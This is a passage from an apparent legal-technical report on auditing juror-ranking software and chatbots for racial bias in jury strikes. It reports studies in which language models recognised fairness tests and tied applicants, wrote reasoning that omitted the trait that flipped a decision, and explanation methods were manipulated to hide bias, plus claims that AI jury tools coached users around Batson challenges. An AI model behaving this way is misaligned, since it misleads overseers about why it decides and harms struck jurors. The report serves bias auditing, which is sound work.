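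Guo (2026) reports in *Batson's Blind Spot* that the gap was widest among jurors who knew the defendant or had a friend or relative accused of a crime. Prosecutors could give a neutral reason for striking these jurors, and apparently used it more readily when the juror was Black. Dunn and Zhuo had found much the same with their decision tree. Among jurors who knew the defendant and had never been accused of a crime themselves, prosecutors struck 85% of the Black jurors and 20% of the others. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Flowers*, had defended the strikes partly by arguing that most of the struck jurors knew Flowers or his family.

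Part of this may have an innocent explanation. "Knows the defendant" covers both a close friend and someone who once sold him a car, and in a segregated district Black jurors may have had closer ties to Black defendants. But closeness is less likely to explain the wide gap among jurors whose relatives or friends had been in trouble with the law, since those ties had nothing to do with the defendant. One of the reporters' examples is weaker evidence. Craft writes that prosecutors struck 96% of Black jurors who had been accused of a crime themselves and 60% of white jurors who had, but Dunn and Zhuo found no statistically significant racial gap in that group.

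An average can hide a racial gap that is larger in some cases than in others. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of four prosecutors who each read a case file. One would charge everybody, one would charge nobody, and two would charge only a Black suspect from a disadvantaged neighbourhood. Race changes the charging rate by 50 percentage points in that neighbourhood and has no effect elsewhere, so the average effect is 25 points. An auditor should therefore report a model's racial gap separately for jurors with a trait that provides a ready excuse for striking them.

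### From a pattern to one strike

The standing objection to these studies is that an average over hundreds of trials cannot reveal why a lawyer struck a particular person. Craft himself says that the Mississippi analysis does not prove that prosecutors struck jurors because they were Black. Transcripts also leave out what lawyers see, such as a juror wearing a suit, acting annoyed or avoiding eye contact, which are examples from *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025). In the Florida county they studied, juries convicted Black defendants about 19 percentage points more often when the defence had used every strike than when it had one left. They infer that lawyers notice real differences between jurors that researchers cannot see.

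But unrecorded impressions would have to be very powerful to explain the gaps. Mitra and Roy measured how powerful with the E-value, which is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) for a risk ratio RR. Their ratio of 1.75 gives an E-value of 2.9, so a hidden trait could explain the gap away only if it were linked to both race and strikes by a risk ratio of at least 2.9 each, beyond everything already in the analysis. Li found a factor of 2.3 "highly plausible", but Mitra and Roy thought that very unlikely. They added that appearance and manner are tied to how people perceive race and so should not count as separate explanations. That answer is weak where the law requires intent, because a lawyer who strikes a juror for scowling may not be thinking about race. The size of the gap is a better answer, because DeCamp and DeCamp calculated that a hidden factor would have to more than quadruple the odds of a strike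 to explain the gap in the Mississippi data.

Average strike rates also limit what can be true of individual jurors. Suppose the matched pairs in Mississippi were alike apart from race. Prosecutors struck 46.0% of the Black jurors, but would then have struck only 10.2% of them had those jurors been white. So at least 78% of the struck Black jurors (35.8 of every 46) would have stayed had they been white. The share could be as high as 100%, because the rates do not show whether any of them would also have been struck if white. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) applies similar bounds to asylum judges, whose grant rates alone do not show how often two of them would agree on the same case.

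The 78% does not identify the jurors, and it measures whether race made a difference, not whether anyone meant it to. But it changes the starting probability of bias for judging a new strike by the same office. In the earlier calculation, four strikes out of eight raised the probability of bias to 31% or 80%, depending on how common bias was beforehand. A record like Evans's puts the starting probability much nearer the higher of the two used there.

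The argument about impressions an auditor can't see mostly does not apply to a juror-ranking model. The prosecutor can still say that he struck a juror for something he noticed in court, but the model had only its inputs, and an auditor with a full log has them too. A juror's demeanor can explain a racial gap in the replay only if someone entered it into the model.

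## Testing what the model's inputs reveal and what it uses

Replaying the prosecutor's model on 50 past panels ruled out luck as the source of its racial gap but left two explanations. The model may score jurors on something relevant to the case that is more common among Black jurors, such as having a convicted relative, or it may be identifying Black jurors through a proxy. To tell these apart, an auditor tests proxy capacity (how well the inputs reveal race) and proxy use (whether the scores depend on that information).

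### Predicting race from the inputs

An auditor can measure capacity by training a second model to predict jurors' race from the first model's inputs, then testing it on jurors it has not seen. If it predicts race well, the vendor achieved little by deleting the race column. If it predicts race poorly, either the inputs reveal little about race or the auditor needs a better second model. The test requires records on hundreds or thousands of jurors, but no access to the vendor's model. Murthy and colleagues asked their mock jurors about race as well as attitudes, so they could run a small version of the test.

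Predicting race from all the inputs together does not identify which feature a vendor would need to remove, so analysts usually test features one at a time. They use correlation or mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both measures average over the whole population, so they can miss a feature that reveals race for only a small group of people.

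Suppose an auditor has records of 12,000 mock jurors, 3,000 of them Black and the rest white. One postcode area has 1,000 of the jurors, 800 of them Black. The correlation between living there and being Black is 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the area had only 100 jurors, 80 of them Black, the correlation would drop to 0.12, although a resident would be just as likely to be Black. A vendor that reviewed only features with correlations above 0.3 would miss the smaller area, and a flexible model could still learn to score its residents differently.

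Weerts and colleagues found this problem in a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Mutual information between sex and a person's relationship to the head of the household was only 0.271, yet nearly everyone listed as a husband was male and nearly everyone listed as a wife was female. The score for race and native country was 0.094, although all 23 people from Laos were Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at the counts for each value of a feature.

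### A test for small pockets

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) turns that suggestion into a rule. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the research and has patent applications pending on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

Sharma's "distributional proxy test" divides a feature's values into regions. Each postcode area can be a region, and an auditor can cut a number such as age into ten equal groups. The auditor finds the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

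T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data. B is the strength of evidence the auditor demands, meaning how many times more likely group members must be than other people to fall in the region. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds that someone belongs to the group by B to give the odds after learning that the person is in the region.

Among the 12,000 mock jurors, π is 25%, so the odds that a randomly chosen juror is Black are 1 to 3. With B = 10, the odds become 10 to 3, and T is 2.5 ÷ 3.25, or about 77%. The test flags the postcode area because it is 80% Black, which is above T. The actual strength of evidence is 12, because 26.7% of the Black jurors live in the area and 2.2% of the white jurors do. The smaller area with 100 jurors gets the same result.

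A fixed cut-off would treat groups unequally. If an auditor flagged only regions where at least 95% of people belonged to a given group, members of a group that made up half the population would have to be at least 19 times as likely as non-members to fall in a region for it to be flagged. Members of a group that made up 3% would have to be about 614 times as likely, so the audit would usually miss proxies for small minorities.

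The result still depends on who chooses B. At B = 19, which Sharma uses for illustration, the threshold for the mock jurors rises to 86% and the same postcode area passes. Sharma leaves the choice to each company and suggests calibrating it against features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. A vendor that picked B after seeing its data could make almost any feature pass, so in litigation the auditor should fix B beforehand. American law supplies no figure, since the Supreme Court left the question open in *Hernandez*.

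In cases where intent does not matter, British courts have sometimes required a proxy to match the protected trait exactly. Weerts and colleagues describe *James v Eastleigh*, in which a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone who paid because of that difference was a man. By that standard, a postcode would be a proxy for being Black only if every resident were Black.

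To check the test, Sharma generated 10,000 artificial records in which one person in five belonged to the group, and built features with known links to membership. Membership rose steadily along one feature, jumped in a narrow band in the middle of another, and was concentrated among the 1% of people with a rare trait in a third. When Sharma gave each feature a peak strength of 40, the highest shares the test measured were 0.89, 0.86 and 0.85. The features' correlations with membership were 0.62, 0.02 and 0.18, so a correlation screen would have caught the steady feature but missed the band. The comparison slightly favors the test because Sharma's band exactly filled one of the ten regions the test examined. Sharma acknowledges that a band straddling two regions looks weaker in both.

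Sharma then applied the test to the census data that Weerts and colleagues had used. With B = 19, it flagged Jamaica and Haiti as native countries that are proxies for being Black. Of the 106 people from Jamaica, 92.5% were Black, yet the correlation between being from Jamaica and being Black was 0.13. Mutual information did worse, ranking being from the United States above being from the Philippines, China or India as a sign of being Asian or Pacific Islander, although only 1% of US natives in the data were. This can happen because mutual information also gives high scores to values that nearly rule a group out.

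The test is unreliable in small regions. If four of the five jurors from a postcode are Black, the share is 80%, but that could easily happen by chance, so Sharma advises using the lower end of a confidence interval. Imputing race also makes the result less accurate. If a method gives Black people an average probability of 0.9 and others an average of 0.1, an area that is 95% Black will appear to be 86% Black. An auditor can lower the threshold to compensate, but not when testing postcodes against race imputed from addresses, because the errors then depend on the feature under test.

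Sharma also gives vendors a way to pass, with a second program that alters a flagged feature until no region stands out while keeping much of its predictive value. On Californian income data, an altered education feature kept roughly half to nine-tenths of the accuracy that the original had added. But the program uses the model's other inputs to alter the feature, and those inputs may still reveal race when combined. A vendor's certificate that every feature passed is therefore weak evidence about the model.

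### When combinations carry race

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who trace the proxy problem to "redundant encodings", meaning that other data repeat the information in the protected attribute. Deleting features one at a time therefore fails.

Suppose a questionnaire has four yes-or-no items, and Black jurors answer "yes" to each 2.5 times as often as white jurors do. Suppose also that the answers are unrelated among jurors of the same race. In a pool that is 25% Black, each "yes" multiplies the odds that a juror is Black rather than white by 2.5.

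| Items answered "yes" | Strength of evidence | Chance that the juror is Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 68% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 84% |
| 4 | 39 | 93% |

No single feature comes near the 77% threshold, so screening features individually would keep all four. If a vendor deleted one anyway, the other three would still give an 84% chance.

Juror questionnaires probably have a lot of this redundancy. Models that Murthy and colleagues trained on random halves of the attitude questions still predicted verdicts fairly well. If the questions overlap that much in what they reveal about verdicts, they may also overlap in what they reveal about race. A vendor that wants to remove information about race should retrain the race-predicting model after each deletion.

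Almost every detailed juror questionnaire would fail a capacity test, even one a lawyer wrote without thinking about race, so failing the test is very weak evidence of discriminatory purpose.

### Changing an input and watching the score

To test whether a model uses postcode, an auditor with the right to query it can change only the postcode in a juror's record and see whether the score changes. This matches Datta and colleagues' definition of influence, under which an input matters if changing it alone can change the result.

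In the running example, the auditor could give all 40 jurors the same postcode. Suppose the model originally recommended striking four Black and four white jurors, and with the postcodes equalized it recommends two Black and six white. Each race would then have a strike rate of 20%, so the postcode accounts for the whole gap. The auditor can also name the Black jurors who dropped off the strike list, which was not possible with the replay of past panels.

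Changing one input at a time can miss a proxy if another input has the same effect. Suppose the model marks down anyone who lives in neighbourhood A or whose social media shows membership of a particular church. If a juror fits both descriptions, the score changes only when the auditor changes both inputs. Changing one input can also falsely suggest a proxy, because the altered record may not describe any real person. If the auditor moves a juror to a rich neighbourhood but leaves the census income of a poor one in the file, the record is unlike any the model was trained on, and the resulting score may be meaningless.

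Researchers also measure how much an input influences the decision. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses Quantitative Input Influence, which replaces a value with one from a randomly chosen person and counts how often the decision changes. Suppose a model recommends striking every juror who lives in neighbourhood A and distrusts the police. Half of the jurors live in A, and 30% of the jurors in each neighbourhood distrust the police. Swapping in a random address changes the decision only when the juror distrusts the police and the new address is in the other neighbourhood, which happens 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time.

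That paper also uses thresholds to define proxy use. One of the model's partial results counts only if its association with the protected attribute is at least ε and its influence on the decision is at least δ. As with B, someone has to choose ε and δ.

To count as proxy use, the same partial result in the model's calculations must both reveal race and influence the score. Datta and colleagues give the example of a shop that uses customers' purchase histories to choose advertisements. The histories reveal who is pregnant and affect the advertisements, but the program may use only purchases that have nothing to do with pregnancy. Similarly, a juror's list of memberships may reveal race through a church but affect the score only through a neighbourhood watch group. An auditor who tested the list as a whole would find that it revealed race and affected the score, and might wrongly report proxy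 use. To avoid that mistake, the auditor usually has to examine the calculations inside the model, or at least vary the church and the watch group separately.

Because *Batson* concerns individual jurors, a test of single decisions is especially useful. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for a minimal set of facts that guarantees a given decision for anyone who shares them. They count the decision as proxy discrimination if everyone who could have those facts belongs to one protected group. In the German credit data they use as an example, no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car. A model rated a male applicant a good risk based on five facts, including that he was single and wanted a car. Sex was not one of the five, but only men in those data could fit them all.

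Sonna and Grastien also prove that whenever such a rule links the inputs to a protected attribute, two models can agree on every real person while only one of them fails a test that flips the attribute. A vendor can therefore remove race from a model without changing any recommendation. But the method depends on rules without exceptions, and one woman who borrows to buy a car would be an exception to this one. Few combinations of juror answers will occur in only one race, so the method will miss most proxies.

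### Features that predict only through race

An auditor with the training data can test whether a feature helps the lawyer predict a juror's leaning once race is known. For example, if 60% of the Black mock jurors and 40% of the white ones lean towards acquittal, whether or not they live in the postcode area that is 80% Black, then knowing whether a juror lives there adds nothing to the prediction.

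| Leaning towards acquittal | In the area | Elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black jurors | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1,320 of 2,200 (60%) | 0 points |
| White jurors | 80 of 200 (40%) | 3,520 of 8,800 (40%) | 0 points |
| All jurors | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 4,840 of 11,000 (44%) | 12 points |

Living in the area predicts a 12-point difference across all jurors but no difference within either race, so a prosecutor who strikes its residents gains only because more of them are Black. This test comes closest of the technical tests to showing intent, provided that the lawyer knew the result.

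Sharma notes that the Federal Reserve defines a proxy in lending in roughly this way, and objects that whether a feature counts as a proxy then depends on what someone is predicting. That dependence is an advantage in a *Batson* dispute, because the judge wants to know why this lawyer struck these jurors in this case. The two approaches can give different results, because an area that affects how its residents lean can reveal race just as well as one that predicts their leanings only through race.

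An auditor can report that the postcode adds at most a few points apart from race, but can rarely report that it adds nothing. That leaves the prosecutor room for a neutral explanation. Even with 12,000 mock jurors, the 95% interval around the gap would be about 4 points either way for Black jurors and 7 for white jurors. With 1,200, only 20 white jurors would live in the area, and their interval would widen to about 22 points either way.

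### Language models that read free text

Some lawyers give juror questionnaires to a general-purpose chatbot instead of using specialised software. Such a model has no fixed list of features to test, and it can infer race from a name, a hobby or a turn of phrase.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, measured how often language models could infer a job applicant's background from ordinary prose. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. All versions listed English as the only language and differed only in a closing section on activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine models with publicly downloadable weights identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the hint was explicit, but when it was faint, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across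 models.

The same models appeared to barely use this information when Chen and Xiao asked them to score the résumés against a job description. Scores for the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most of the models shortlisted every applicant, so the exercise had little power to detect discrimination.

Other text may reveal less about ethnicity. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that were written by language models and then anonymised. Signs of Turkish or German ethnicity were weak, but gender remained detectable, partly because the models kept using *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, in women's résumés.

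### Swapping names and dialects

The usual way to test whether a language model uses race is to change the name in its input and keep everything else the same. Economists developed this test by sending employers fictitious applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked whether to call the applicant back. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. It gave the two profiles different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

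Those results don't transfer directly to juries. Developers have had good reason to train models not to prefer white job applicants, but they may not have trained out an association between Black names and leniency towards defendants. Such an association would make a model recommend Black jurors to the defence and recommend that the prosecution strike them.

An average gap near zero can also hide many decisions that depend on names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that language models summarised identical résumés differently depending on the name, without consistently favouring either group, and that these differences made later hiring judgments unstable. A standard fairness audit would report no bias. *Batson* protects each juror, so an error against one juror isn't offset by an error in favour of another. But the auditor must also swap names within the same race, because a model that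 reacts as much to those swaps as to swaps between races is erratic and may not be responding to race.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how much an audit's design matters. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the applicant's name. They asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after they corrected for the number of tests. Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant after the correction.

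When asked later what a side-by-side comparison of identical applications had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied the applicants in every such comparison, even when only a hobby differed. To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the applicants' quality as well and balanced it across races. In those rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places. That effect was about twice the size of the largest racial effect in the same rankings, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

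Chen and Xiao found a larger distortion when models could not declare a tie. The models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and minority résumés appeared to win only 39% as often as Anglo ones. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. In hiring research, forcing a choice counts as a flaw in the audit, but in jury selection a lawyer with eight strikes has to choose and may ask the chatbot for a strict ranking. An auditor should reproduce the lawyer's request exactly, then shuffle the list of jurors to learn which strikes depended on its order.

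Realistic detail in a test can also change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that telling a model not to discriminate nearly removed racial gaps in simple résumé tests. But when they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. For Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the racial gap grew from 2% to 11%. The gaps did not depend on names alone, since models also favoured applicants whose résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over similar applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory.

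Vohra and Ravikiran reported near-zero gaps, but they used minimal prompts and newer models, so their results don't contradict these findings. Earlier audits also disagree. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several in which models favoured white names, including a study of more than 750,000 prompts. The safest inference is that a result holds only for the model, prompt and format that produced it. An audit of a chatbot's juror rankings therefore needs the saved prompt, including the lawyer's description of the case.

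A juror's writing can signal race even if the lawyer removes the name. Sharma cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models gave worse outcomes to speakers of African American English because of their dialect alone. Sharma also cites a 2026 study by Kondapally and colleagues, in which this bias grew when models compared texts in different dialects side by side, much as they would when ranking jurors. An auditor could rewrite jurors' answers in another dialect and compare the scores. But a rewrite can change the tone or meaning, so independent readers should first check that the two versions make the same point.

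### Tests inside the model

An auditor with access to a language model's weights can look for race in its internal calculations. The model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers called activations. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features. They gave two of Google's Gemma 2 models hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white.

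In both models, the best predictor responded strongly to the words "African American" and also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. Used alone, this feature separated Black from white patients with a score of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is guessing. These scores measure how well the feature reveals race and don't show whether the models use it.

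To see whether the feature could affect decisions, Ahsan and Wallace artificially strengthened it while the models judged whether each of 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of patients rated at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature linked to white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the first feature also represents gunshots and prison, which alone might make a patient seem violent. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the models rely on the feature when nobody strengthens it.

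For an audit, removing race is a better test than adding it. Karvonen and Marks calculated a model's average activations for text about Black and white people, and took the difference as a direction, u, that represents race. At every layer they then replaced each activation v with:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit gives every applicant the same neutral value on that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the edit, racial gaps in the realistic hiring tests usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. Karvonen and Marks derived the direction from unrelated artificial examples, yet the edit also shrank the gaps that came from college names. This makes it more likely that the models were inferring race from the colleges, not just judging the colleges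 themselves.

An auditor could ask a chatbot for strike recommendations on the prosecutor's 40 jurors, with and without this edit. If two Black jurors dropped off the strike list when the race direction was neutralised, the original recommendations probably depended on that direction. The auditor should also neutralise unrelated directions of the same size, to check that the list doesn't change with every edit. Few defendants will be able to run this test, because the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not release their weights.

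### Can an auditor change a juror's race?

Many of these tests compare a person with an imagined version of the same person who has a different race, and critics of counterfactual reasoning doubt that this makes sense. Weerts and colleagues describe a practical objection and a deeper one. The practical objection is that nobody can change a person's race, so nobody can check by experiment whether it caused a decision. The deeper one is that a person's race could not change while the rest of their life stayed the same. For example, a Black juror may distrust the police because she grew up in a segregated neighbourhood and the police often stopped her brother. If an auditor changes only her recorded race, the imagined white juror has a history that race largely produced. But if the auditor also changes that history and the distrust that came from it, the comparison is with a different person.

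Defenders of counterfactual tests reply that the tests force auditors to state exactly what they are comparing. That reply works well for juror software, because the auditor changes the model's input, not the juror. "Replacing this surname moved the juror from twelfth to fifth on the strike list" is a claim about the model that an auditor can check without settling what race is. The objection also does not apply to capacity tests and comparisons within each race, which compare groups of real people and do not require imagining anyone as a different race.

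The objection does show that an unchanged score doesn't prove a model is fair. A name is a weak signal of race, and it also suggests class and sometimes foreignness, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge. A model can give the surname no weight and still score the juror lower because of her neighbourhood and her distrust of the police. Whether that counts as race discrimination depends on how a proxy is defined, and swapping names can't settle that question.

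A changed score also does not always reveal the reason for a decision. In *B v A*, a British case that Weerts and colleagues discuss, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had not been a woman. The tribunal held that the reason was the end of the relationship and that her sex was only part of the background. Similarly, a model's recommendation may depend on race while the lawyer who follows it acts for some other reason.

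| Test | Access the auditor needs | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict race from all the inputs | Inputs and recorded race for many jurors | The inputs together reveal race | The model may not use the information |
| Distributional proxy test | Inputs and recorded race for many jurors | Some value or range of a feature is concentrated in one group | It misses combinations, and the result depends on who chooses B |
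| Change one input | The right to query the model | The score depends on that input | Backup proxies hide the effect, and altered records may describe nobody |
| Measure the influence of partial results | Usually the model's weights or code | A calculation that tracks race also affects decisions | Somebody has to choose the thresholds for association and influence |
| Find facts that guarantee a decision | The model's decision rule, and reliable facts about the population | Only members of one group could have received the decision for those reasons | It works only for rules without exceptions |
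| Compare votes within each race | Training data with votes and race | The feature is useful only as a sign of race | Small samples cannot rule out a modest effect unrelated to race |
| Swap names or dialects | The same language model and the saved prompt | The model responds to a signal of race | Names also signal class, models recognise tests, and the order of the list affects rankings |
| Strengthen a race feature inside the model | The model's weights | The feature can change decisions | The model may rely on it little in normal use, and it may represent other things |
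| Neutralise race inside the model | The model's weights | The original decisions probably depended on race | The direction may carry other information, and any disturbance may alter a ranking |

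## Checking the reasons given for a strike

Querying the prosecutor's model can show what affects its scores, but a *Batson* ruling depends on the reason the lawyer gives the judge, and software can now write that reason. Suppose the prosecutor in the running example tells the judge that he struck all four Black jurors because each has a relative with a criminal conviction. The program had printed "convicted relative" beside their names.

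An auditor has to distinguish between what affected the score, what explanation the program printed and what the prosecutor told the judge. All three may match. But the court transcript would look the same if the program put jurors on the strike list because of their address and printed a different reason, which the prosecutor repeated in good faith. It would also look the same if the prosecutor chose the strikes himself and borrowed the program's wording because it sounded neutral.

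### Reasons written by software

The judge has to weigh the reason the lawyer actually gave. In *Miller-El v. Dretke*, a federal appeals court had defended the removal of Warren, a Black panel member, by pointing to his general ambivalence about the death penalty, which the prosecutor had never mentioned. The U.S. Supreme Court called this substitution an error because *Batson* "does not call for a mere exercise in thinking up any rational basis". A vendor that analyses its model after the objection and finds a respectable factor behind the score offers the same kind of substitute. The analysis may still be useful evidence about the model, but it cannot replace the reason the prosecutor gave.

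An explanation that the program saved before the strike is better evidence than one produced afterward, though it may be no more truthful. Serra, who wants courts to replace the intent test with a standard based on strike patterns, reports that in testing, AI jury tools coached users on getting around *Batson* challenges. Nobody has measured how often lawyers ask for such help.

Lawyers could supply neutral reasons for strikes before they had software. A step-two reason need not be persuasive, and DeSoto County News reports that Mississippi's highest court never ruled in favour of a struck Black juror between 2015 and 2025. Prosecutors' reasons in those cases included a "bad vibe". Software makes neutral reasons quicker to produce and probably more consistent, which matters because shifting explanations are a classic sign of pretext. But it can also leave a record. A saved prompt showing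 that a prosecutor chose a juror to strike and then asked for a reason would be very strong evidence for a challenger, provided that the judge ordered its disclosure.

### Do the explanations match the model?

Data scientists often explain a single prediction with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to it. For a struck juror, the result might be "convicted relative, 10 points; address, 1 point", which a lawyer could easily give the judge as a reason for the strike. But a separate program makes these estimates after the model has produced its score, and they can be wrong.

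Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can also make the estimates look fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments on predictions of income and reoffending in which both methods gave fair-looking explanations of models that discriminated. The deception barely reduced the models' accuracy. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the reoffending experiment, then tested combinations of the two methods, some of which were much better at revealing the hidden bias.

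Better explanation methods help, but an auditor should not depend on them. The survey cites a proof that this kind of deception remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. None of these experiments involved jury software, so they justify checking a vendor's explanations but not assuming that any vendor has faked them.

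General-purpose chatbots give their reasons in prose, often after writing out intermediate steps called a chain of thought. This text can omit the factor that decided the outcome. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models decide on job interviews, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one trait, such as the racial association of the applicant's name, and examined the cases where the decision flipped. They called a bias "unverbalized" if the trait shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

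Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning called the same ratio of debt to income insurmountable in the application it rejected and tolerable in the one it approved, and mentioned religion in neither. If a lawyer struck one juror over an answer but accepted the same answer from another, a judge would have good reason to suspect pretext. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the sentence about religion changed the decision.

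Race had a similar effect in the hiring test, where five of the seven models favoured applicants with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points and did not usually cite race. These results are relevant to jury selection because race affected decisions and the written reasons did not reveal it. They do not show that a chatbot would recommend striking Black jurors, since all the unstated racial effects in the study favoured the minority applicant.

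The method uses another language model to judge whether the reasoning cited a trait, and that model agreed with human reviewers 84% of the time. When Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to be biased, the method caught 85% of the planted biases. It does not recognise reasoning that cites a proxy instead of the trait itself. That is the most important case for *Batson*, because a judge may accept a chatbot's written objection to a juror's "ties to the neighbourhood" as neutral.

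A model may still use race in a decision after calling it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often added that such traits were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted these disclaimers as mentions, so they could not report a hidden bias there even if the trait had affected the decision.

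Researchers disagree about how much more faithfully reasoning models explain their decisions than ordinary models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that reasoning models' written steps generally match their decisions better, but not completely. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were much more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the test used only exam questions with a hint about the answer the user preferred. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a closely related ordinary one on loan decisions and found the same number of unverbalized biases in both. The most likely explanation is that faithfulness varies with the task, so a good result on exam questions is weak evidence that a model will be faithful when ranking jurors.

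Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found a correlation below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36% of the variation in bias in the answer. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact figures will have changed. The studies still show that a chatbot's reasons don't prove why it ranked a juror low.

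In *Ethical Jury Selection in the AI Era*, Black (2025) encourages lawyers to use AI in court with "insight, integrity, and care". According to Karabin (2025), Black also warns that a tool with biased programming may lead a lawyer to make discriminatory strikes. The obvious precaution for a conscientious lawyer is to ask the program why it recommends a strike, but a chatbot will give a fluent answer that may have little to do with how it ranked the jurors.

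### Re-scoring the jurors who fit the reason

Comparative juror analysis requires only a record of who fit the stated reason and who was not struck, so an auditor can do it without trusting an explanation. In the running example, ten members of the panel have a convicted relative.

| Jurors with a convicted relative | Struck | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4 | 0 |
| White | 1 | 5 |

The other three white jurors whom the prosecutor struck have no convicted relative, so he must have had some other reason for striking them.

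There are 252 ways to choose five people from these ten, and only six of them include all four Black jurors. Random choice would produce this result 2.4% of the time, compared with 9% for the split across the whole panel. The prosecutor's own reason determined which ten people to compare, so the auditor did not search the panel for a suspicious subgroup. This is already useful evidence, and the auditor can get it without access to the model.

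The prosecutor will answer that the five white jurors who stayed differed in other ways. A judge can only decide whether to believe a lawyer who relied on his own judgement, but if the lawyer relied on a model, an auditor with the saved inputs can change them and see which difference affected its output.

Suppose the model gives every juror 40 points, and a higher score means a stronger lean towards acquittal. It adds 10 points for a convicted relative, 12 for living in neighbourhood A and up to 6 for answers about the police. Of the ten jurors in this group, the five who were struck live in A and the five who stayed live in B. The auditor scores all ten again, first with the convicted relative removed and then with every address changed to B.

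| Jurors with a convicted relative | Original score | Relative removed | Everyone in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Black jurors, struck | 63 to 66 | 53 to 56 | 51 to 54 |
| One white juror, struck | 64 | 54 | 52 |
| Five white jurors, kept | 50 to 56 | 40 to 46 | 50 to 56 |

Removing the relative lowers all ten scores by 10 points and leaves the jurors in the same order. The relative did add to each score, so the stated reason is not false, but it cannot explain why the model put five of these people on the strike list and left the other five off. The address can explain the difference, because changing every juror's address to B brings the scores of the struck jurors within the range of those who stayed.

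Real models are rarely this simple. A model might add 18 points for a convicted relative if the juror lives in A but only 4 if the juror lives in B. Removing the relative from the input would then lower the Black jurors' scores much more than the scores of the white jurors who stayed. This would show that the model applies the stated reason unequally, as a biased lawyer might.

Re-scoring cannot show that the address stands in for race, because the model scored the white juror from A the same way it scored the Black jurors. To test that, the auditor still has to compare past jurors' votes within each race.

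It also doesn't show what the prosecutor was thinking. He may have believed the printed reason, known about the address, or ignored the scores and spared white jurors whom the model had listed.

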